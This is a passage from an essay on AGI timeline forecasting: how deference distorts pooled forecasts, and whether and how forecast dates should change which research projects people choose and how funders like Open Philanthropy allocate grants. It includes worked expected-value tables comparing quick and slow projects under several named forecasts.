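*Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) describes another of Zollman's models, in which people adopt whichever belief most of their neighbours hold. This often makes them more likely to end up right, because they start with independent information and the majority belief combines it. Weatherall and O'Connor expect less benefit when people's information isn't independent. They also describe a model in which people share opinions instead of evidence. When everyone is linked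 to one central person, the desire to conform makes stated opinions particularly uninformative, while people with few links are more likely to say what they think.

### Saying where a forecast comes from

If people said where their dates came from, others could count each source once. Clarke proposed that anyone who reports a timeline should name the person they defer to and explain how, and that anyone who asks for one should ask where it came from. In one of his model answers, someone put their own numbers into Cotra's framework after half an hour's thought and got 2030, but doesn't know whether they accept its assumptions. In another, someone defers to Cotra because she seems to have thought about timelines the most. In a third, someone has no independent view and doesn't know whom to follow.

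One simple rule for combining opinions is to multiply your own odds by the other person's. If you think AGI by 2040 is 60% likely and someone with separate evidence also says 60%, your odds go from 1.5 to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or 69%. If ten people say 60% and you treat them all as independent, you end up at 99%. If all ten got the figure from Cotra, you should have stopped at 69%. A reader of Clarke's post proposed a survey to measure how far people depart from this rule when they hear someone else's probability.

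The other common proposal is for experts to state their independent impression separately from their all-things-considered view. According to *Independent impression*, the distinction is old but came into wider use only around 2017, when Gregory Lewis independently made the same distinction between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

*EA Concepts* explains the benefit of sharing your own impression with an example of two friends discussing whether it will rain. Aaron thinks the chance is 60% and says so. Max's own impression is 80%, and he averages the two to get 70%. When Aaron asks for his view, Max says 70%, so Aaron averages that with his own 60% and gets 65%. They used the same rule but got different answers because Max's figure already included Aaron's. If Max had given his original 80%, both would have reached 70%.

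The AI Futures Project's August update follows both practices fairly well. Lifland and colleagues list their model's inputs, show how each forecaster adjusted its result, and say where Kokotajlo deferred.

Disclosing the sources of a forecast takes work, and most people who quote a date in conversation won't do it. One commenter spent a year asking people whom they deferred to and found that most didn't answer. Admitting to having no view can also be embarrassing, which gives people a reason to present a borrowed opinion as their own. If a field treats independent impressions as a sign of seriousness, more people will probably claim to have them without thinking more independently.

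Even honest people find it hard to keep the two figures separate, partly because nobody can say exactly how much you must check another person's argument before it counts as your own.

People can also quote the wrong figure. A forecaster's independent impression is better for pooling with other forecasts, but it is often less accurate than their all-things-considered view, and so a worse guide for someone making a decision. A newspaper could mislead readers by reporting only a forecaster's impression of 2029 if the forecaster, after considering other opinions, would plan around 2034.

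When forecasters name the people they follow, they don't show whom they ignore. A commenter on Clarke's post described "anti-deference", in which people in AI safety dismiss critics such as Gary Marcus and may even move their AGI forecasts earlier because he thinks AGI is far off. They may also overlook fields that have few links to their own community, such as cognitive science or the history of technology. Two forecasters who name different sources can still share an error if neither has read anything from those fields.

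## When a timeline should change what a researcher works on

A researcher can weigh every forecast correctly and find that the result doesn't change their plans. Someone who would spend next year testing AI for dangerous abilities whether AGI comes in 2029 or 2045 doesn't need to know which date is right, but a student choosing between a job now and a five-year PhD might.

### Why the date may matter little

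Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that most people should plan around a wide distribution of timelines rather than a short or long one. Well-informed people have disagreed for years, and he thinks it unreasonable to assume that one's own side sees more clearly than the other. The experts' own distributions are wide too, even Kokotajlo's. Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI runs from three to 100 years away, with a median of 2038.

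Ord doesn't think uncertainty lets people plan around whichever date they like. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan only for the 80% chance that it won't. Waiting for certainty won't work either, because by the time it comes, only hasty responses will be possible.

Ord's main practical point is that people give up on slow projects too easily. A book takes about five years to have its effect, and he sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book's expected value is 80% of what it would otherwise be. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time, since a best option is often several times better than the next one. One example of a slow project is Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to charity. Ord co-founded it in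 2009, and it now has more than 10,000 members. It is a somewhat favourable example, because most new organisations never grow so large.

Miles Brundage made a different argument in 2022, when he worked on AI policy at OpenAI. He thought forecasts had already done their most useful job, which was to show that AGI this century was a serious possibility, and that slightly better surveys wouldn't persuade the people who still doubted it. He also thought that most of the necessary work, including better risk assessment, cooperation between developers and basic safety research, was the same for any plausible date. In 2020 he and his colleagues had been confident that language and image models would improve a lot by 2022. This hadn't helped them prepare much, because they couldn't foresee the particular risks of each new system.

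A commenter gave Brundage some exceptions. If AGI within ten years becomes twice as likely, a funder can justify paying twice as much for something that would help only if AGI arrives by then. A technology that takes 30 years to have an effect loses more than half its importance for someone whose median AGI timeline is 20 years. Brundage agreed that very large funding decisions were a good counterexample.

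Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks people already know enough to act. She wants an indefinite pause in the development of the most advanced models, whichever of the forecast dates is right. She argues that people whose plans change with every new forecast should find less fragile plans. She has seen people abandon projects that might have peaked in 2029, then spend months looking for a faster project that turned out to be worse. Her argument is most convincing for people who already agree with her about what to do. One reply listed decisions that do depend on the date, such as whether to go to graduate school, when a philanthropist should spend, and which US administration campaigners need to persuade.

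Governments have the best reason to prepare for many dates, because they can do many things at once. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing how likely it is. They recommend starting with whatever is useful on any timeline, such as staff who can test AI systems. Strict near-term safety rules make sense only if AGI is close, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs makes sense only if it is far away. Sarma and colleagues want security measures to assume the earlier plausible dates, since being unprepared for a dangerous AI ability would do far more harm than opening a testing centre too soon. Help for people who lose their jobs can wait until job losses are visible, but the laws and budgets for it take years to arrange.

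They also write that it makes little operational difference whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030. That is hard to accept, since they admit that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time on the shortest timelines. Three more years could determine whether those preparations are useful.

### Why early arrival may deserve extra weight

In a reply to *Broad Timelines*, Ryan Greenblatt agrees with Ord that the distribution should be wide, but says that most people should focus on early arrival. Fewer people work on AI safety now than probably will later, so each of them has more influence if AI comes soon. They can also tailor their work to companies and models that already exist. Greenblatt thinks early arrival would be more dangerous, and that most work does more good where the danger is greater. He adds that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes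 late, and that the reverse is less true.

Ord accepts the first of these points, and says the effect can be larger than the risk of finishing too late. But he suspects that people in AI safety are now betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it. He isn't sure, because nobody has a full list of what they are working on.

Researchers don't always have more influence in scenarios where AI is more dangerous. One of Ord's readers points out that the sooner AI arrives, the less likely researchers are to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. That makes alignment research look worse and efforts to slow AI down look better. Greenblatt has most sympathy for another objection, that much of the work should aim to make the long-term future as good as possible, beyond preventing disaster, and that people may have more influence over this if AI arrives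 late. He doesn't currently agree with it but is very uncertain.

Greenblatt has also argued that the exact median rarely matters. He thinks a median 15 years away calls for much the same actions as one six years away, but that raising the chance of fully automated AI research within three years from 20% to 50% should change plans substantially. Commenting on the August update he wrote with colleagues, Lifland similarly says that a one-year difference matters more when AI may be months away than when it is a decade away. The ratio between two medians isn't the right measure of how much plans should change either, because medians of one day and ten days would call for nearly the same actions.

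### A choice between two projects

Suppose a researcher can choose a quick project, which takes two years and is worth 1, or a slow project, which takes six years and is worth 2. Neither is worth anything unless the researcher finishes it before AI arrives. If S(t) is the chance that AI has not arrived by year t, the quick project is worth S(2) on average and the slow one is worth 2 × S(6). The slow project is better when

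S(6) / S(2) > 1/2

The left side is the chance that AI hasn't arrived by year six, given that it hasn't arrived by year two. Arrival in the first two years ruins both projects, so it doesn't affect the choice between them.

If AI has the same chance of arriving every year, S(6) / S(2) equals S(4), and the slow project wins whenever the median is more than four years away. Greenblatt's examples then look like this:

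| Forecast | Value of quick project | Value of slow project |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 6 years | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Median of 15 years | 0.91 | 1.52 |
| 20% chance within three years | 0.86 | 1.28 |
| 50% chance within three years | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The slow project is the better choice with a median of either six or 15 years, but not if the chance of arrival within three years rises to 50%. This supports Greenblatt, though only for projects of roughly this length. If the slow project took 12 years, it would be the better choice only with a median more than ten years away, so the decision would depend on whether the median was six years or 15.

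For a researcher starting in December 2026, the two projects would end in December 2028 and December 2032. Kokotajlo's August forecast gave a 50% chance of the automated coder by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. December 2028 is 13 months into the 29 months between those dates, so a straight line gives 50 + 40 × 13/29 ≈ 68%, leaving a 32% chance of no automated coder by then. By December 2032, that chance is at most 10%. The AI Futures Project reports that Halstead's median was January 2029 and that he put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The same straight-line method gives a 52% chance of no automated coder at the end of 2028 and 28% at the end of 2032.

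But an automated coder isn't transformative AI. Most safety research would still be useful immediately after a company stopped needing programmers, so these figures understate the value of both projects, especially the slow one. The next table therefore adds three forecasts of later events from early 2026. Ord used Kokotajlo's forecast to calculate a 28% chance that TED-AI (AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks) would arrive before the US presidential term ends in January 2029, and a further 35% chance that it would arrive during the next term. Greenblatt gave a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five, which is ten percentage points a year. Ord's own figures for transformative AI are 10% within three years, 20% within five and 50% by 2038. The years in Greenblatt's and Ord's rows count from early 2026.

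| Forecast | No arrival by year two | No arrival by year six | Quick project | Slow project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, automated coder | 32% | 10% at most | 0.32 | 0.20 at most |
| Halstead, automated coder | 52% | 28% | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Kokotajlo, TED-AI | 72% | 37% | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Greenblatt, AI research fully automated | 80% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ord, transformative AI | 93% | 76% | 0.93 | 1.52 |

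The quick project is clearly better under Kokotajlo's forecast for the automated coder, but the slow one is very slightly better under his forecast for TED-AI. A researcher who accepts his forecasts therefore still has to decide which event would make their work useless. Three of the five rows are close to a tie, so small changes could reverse them. For example, the slow project leads by only 0.53 to 0.51 if we replace the straight lines between Halstead's dates with a constant monthly chance.

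The value of the projects matters at least as much as the date. If the slow project were worth 4 instead of 2, it would be the better choice in every row except possibly the first. Few researchers can judge the value of their own future work to within a factor of two. This is a strong argument for Ord's and Brundage's side.

All these forecasts predate METR's November estimate, but news that AI may arrive very soon doesn't necessarily favour the quick project. Suppose Halstead had responded by adding a 40% chance that the automated coder arrives in the second half of 2027, and had scaled down the rest of his distribution in proportion. The quick project's expected value would fall to 0.31 and the slow one's to 0.34, so the slow one would still be the better choice. But a six-month project worth 0.5 would move from third place, at 0.41 on Halstead's August figures, to first, at about 0.45.

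Greenblatt's argument about influence needs one more number. Let L be how many times as much finished work is worth if AI arrives between years two and six, compared with later arrival. The quick project is then worth L × [S(2) − S(6)] + S(6). The slow project is still worth 2 × S(6), so it wins only if

S(6) > L × [S(2) − S(6)]

On Halstead's forecast, the quick project is worth more than the slow one once L exceeds 28/24, or about 1.2. On Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI, an L of 1.1 is enough. On Greenblatt's probabilities, the two projects are worth exactly the same without this factor, so in this example his case for focusing on early arrival depends entirely on the extra influence, which nobody has measured. On Ord's forecast, the quick project is worth more only if work is more than four times as valuable when AI arrives early.

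### What it is worth to study timelines

A researcher who is unsure of the date could study the forecasts before choosing. The value of doing so is

chance that it changes the choice × gain from the change − value of the time spent

Suppose the researcher treats the automated coder as the deadline and thinks Kokotajlo and Halstead are equally likely to be right. On average the quick project is worth 0.42 and the slow one at most 0.39, so they would choose the quick one. If they learned that Halstead was right, they would switch and gain 0.05. There is a 50% chance of that, so even a perfect answer is worth only 0.025 on average. A month of study would reduce the value of the quick project by about one twenty-fourth, or 0.0175. The study is therefore worthwhile only if it has at least a 70% chance of settling the question, on which the two forecasters still disagree.

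The result is different for a researcher who may be using the wrong kind of forecast. Suppose they chose the quick project because of Kokotajlo's dates for the automated coder, but see a 10% chance that a month of reading would convince them that transformative AI is the right deadline and that Ord's forecast is about right. Switching projects would then gain 0.59, so the expected gain from the month of reading is 0.059, compared with a loss of at most 0.04.

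Studying timelines is therefore worth little when two projects are nearly tied, because choosing the wrong one makes little difference, or when one is so much better that no plausible forecast would change the choice. Refining a median forecast from 2031 to 2032 will rarely be worth the effort.

This calculation counts only the researcher's own choice. If a forecaster's published analysis is worth 0.001 to each of 100 readers, the total is 0.1, which would justify more than five months of work at the first researcher's rate. So it can make sense for a few people to study timelines full time while most others don't. Brundage likewise wanted people with special skills to continue, though he thought the subject got too much attention from everyone else.

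### What the reasons add to the date

Two researchers with a median forecast of 2032 for transformative AI can still have good reason to choose different projects. If one expects it to be a larger version of today's language models, experiments on today's models should teach them a lot about it. If the other expects it to come from a method nobody has found yet, the same experiments may be of little use by 2032, and more general theory looks better.

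Ord makes a similar point about politics and business. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the president, the leading companies and the main technology will probably be the same as now. By 2035, a financial crash may have removed some of those companies, China may have overtaken the United States in chips, and unemployment may have changed what voters want from AI policy. He concludes that people who take late arrival seriously should put less effort into plans tailored to today's companies, and should consider policies that are politically impossible now. They should also avoid claims that would discredit them if nothing dramatic happens for ten years.

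The reasons behind a forecast also show how much warning to expect. Greenblatt thinks arguing hard about timelines is worthwhile when they seem to have a large chance of being very short, such as more than 25% within two years. But he notes that someone who expects a single discovery to cause very fast progress may not become that confident until it is too late. That person has to prepare in advance, while someone who expects coding uplift to rise steadily can start a slow project and keep watching the trend.

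A warning is most useful to people who can change course. Suppose the researcher can stop the slow project any time after year two and publish a version worth 0.5, provided they see AI coming. The slow project is then worth 0.5 × [S(2) − S(6)] + 2 × S(6). On Halstead's forecast for the automated coder, the slow project's value rises from 0.57 to 0.68. On Kokotajlo's, it could be as high as 0.31, almost the same as the quick project's 0.32. Elmore's related advice is to count everything a project achieves along the way, not just what it achieves at its peak.

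A researcher can't tell from a date alone whether to expect such a warning. In Kokotajlo's 2023 scenario, someone relying on Erdil's estimates would have had about six months' warning. That might be enough to publish a half-finished book but not to start a new research programme.

### Spreading a field's effort

A researcher usually has to choose one project, but a field can pursue both kinds. Open Philanthropy has set out a case for dividing money between several worldviews when a funder is very uncertain and would get rapidly diminishing returns from backing only one. It also describes the case against, which is that a funder who wants to do the most good on average, and doesn't mind the risk of achieving nothing, might put everything behind its best guess.

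Diminishing returns make the difference. Suppose four times as many people on one kind of project achieve only twice as much, so that total value grows with the square root of the number of people. If a fraction x of the field works on quick projects and the rest on slow ones, the total is proportional to

S(2) × √x + 2 × S(6) × √(1 − x)

This is largest when moving one more person in either direction would gain nothing, which happens when

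x / (1 − x) = [S(2) / (2 × S(6))]²

Under Halstead's forecast for the automated coder, 45% of the field should work on quick projects and the rest on slow ones. Under Kokotajlo's, at least 72% should work on quick projects. A lone researcher should choose a slow project under Halstead's forecast and a quick one under Kokotajlo's, but a field that switched from one forecast to the other might have to reassign only about a quarter of its people.

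A researcher should therefore ask what others are doing as well as when AI will arrive. If 90% of the field already works on quick projects, the next person could do nearly twice as much good on a slow one, even under Kokotajlo's forecast. People also differ in what they can do quickly. For a student whose quick project would be worth only 0.2, the slow one is the better choice if S(6) is more than a tenth of S(2), which is true of every forecast in the table except possibly the first.

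Funders who all rely on the same early date can leave slow work without support, and if AI doesn't arrive for 30 years, they will all have made the same mistake. One advocate of research on enhancing human intelligence recalls raising the subject with more than five funders, all of whom dismissed it because they thought timelines were short. This is one person's recollection, and the funders may have had other reasons too.

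### Open Philanthropy's timelines and its grants

Eliezer Yudkowsky complains that Open Philanthropy, a funder, made the opposite mistake and expected AI too late. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he says that around 2020 the organisation held a median timeline of about 30 years and put the chance that AI would ruin the world at less than 10%. Staff had told him that the organisation would base decisions about funding MIRI, his research institute, on roughly those views. He asks for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines or greater fears controlled substantial money before ChatGPT came out.

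Yudkowsky was not satisfied that Open Philanthropy had publicly allowed a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. He compared this to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship telling the passengers that it has a 10% chance of sinking within the next week. He also said that when Open Philanthropy held a contest inviting people to change its views on AI, all the prize money went to entries arguing for later dates or lower risk.

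A researcher whose centre had received money from Open Philanthropy agreed that this summary of the organisation's beliefs was reasonable. But the researcher thought the beliefs had made little difference to grants for technical work, because funders nearly always prefer to act on the possibility that AI will arrive early, when they can have more influence. Someone from Open Philanthropy had once refused to share their own beliefs with the centre's staff, so that the staff wouldn't adapt their work to them.

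Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thought most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending had been aimed at scenarios in which AI came sooner, and was more dangerous, than Yudkowsky's summary implied. He said its grants would have been very different if it had simply assumed that AI was more than 30 years away. As evidence, he cited a 2016 essay in which Holden Karnofsky gave AGI more than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and said this was an important reason he gave AI high priority.

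Karnofsky, who oversaw the organisation's AI work from 2016 to 2022, also replied. He said he had spent a lot of time asking what to fund if only ten, five or three years remained, and he had thought a 10–50% chance of AGI by 2036 was enough to justify urgent action. He now puts the chance above 50% by about 2031, so he accepts that people may call his old timelines bad. But he thinks predicting well and deciding well are different skills, and compares himself to a trader who can decide whether to buy a stock without forecasting its exact price. Many people with the shortest timelines had wanted him to fund less policy work and give money faster, and he still thinks both would have been mistakes.

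The square-root example can test part of this defence. Suppose some work helps only if AI arrives by 2036, the rest helps only if it arrives later, and people have five times as much influence if it arrives early. A funder who gives early arrival a 10% chance should spend about 24% of the budget on the first kind of work, while a funder who gives it a 50% chance should spend 96%. Karnofsky is therefore right that even a 10% chance can justify a lot of urgent work, but the two ends of his range lead to very different budgets. The difference is smaller if work aimed at early arrival also helps when AI arrives late, as Greenblatt believes.

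The 2016 essay is the best evidence in the dispute, because Karnofsky wrote it nine years before Yudkowsky made his accusation. Most of the other evidence is what people remember, and those people made grants, received them or, in Yudkowsky's case, ran an institute that wanted them. Nobody in the discussion went through the grants one by one to see which arrival dates they were meant for. The evidence shows that the possibility that AI might arrive early influenced Open Philanthropy's spending, but not whether it did so enough.

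Yudkowsky had also accused people in effective altruism at Oxford of having bad timelines. Ord gives figures from the time in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. In 2017 he ran an exercise with staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in which eight people drew their probability distributions for when AGI would arrive, without seeing one another's. Their medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle value was 2034.

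Yudkowsky told one critic that Open Philanthropy's staff had been earnest but underestimated how hard it is to keep one's beliefs from drifting towards what suits funders and friends. He may be right, but many people with no such ties also gave late dates, including the superforecasters of 2022. Another critic objects that nobody can call the timelines bad yet, because AGI hasn't arrived.

Open Philanthropy's defenders have a weaker answer to the charge that it promoted late dates. They say it published Cotra's report to improve the discussion, and it may well have hedged its own grants in case AI arrived early. But a student who took only the 2050 median from the report wouldn't have known to hedge, and might have chosen a much slower career plan than Open Philanthropy's staff would have recommended.
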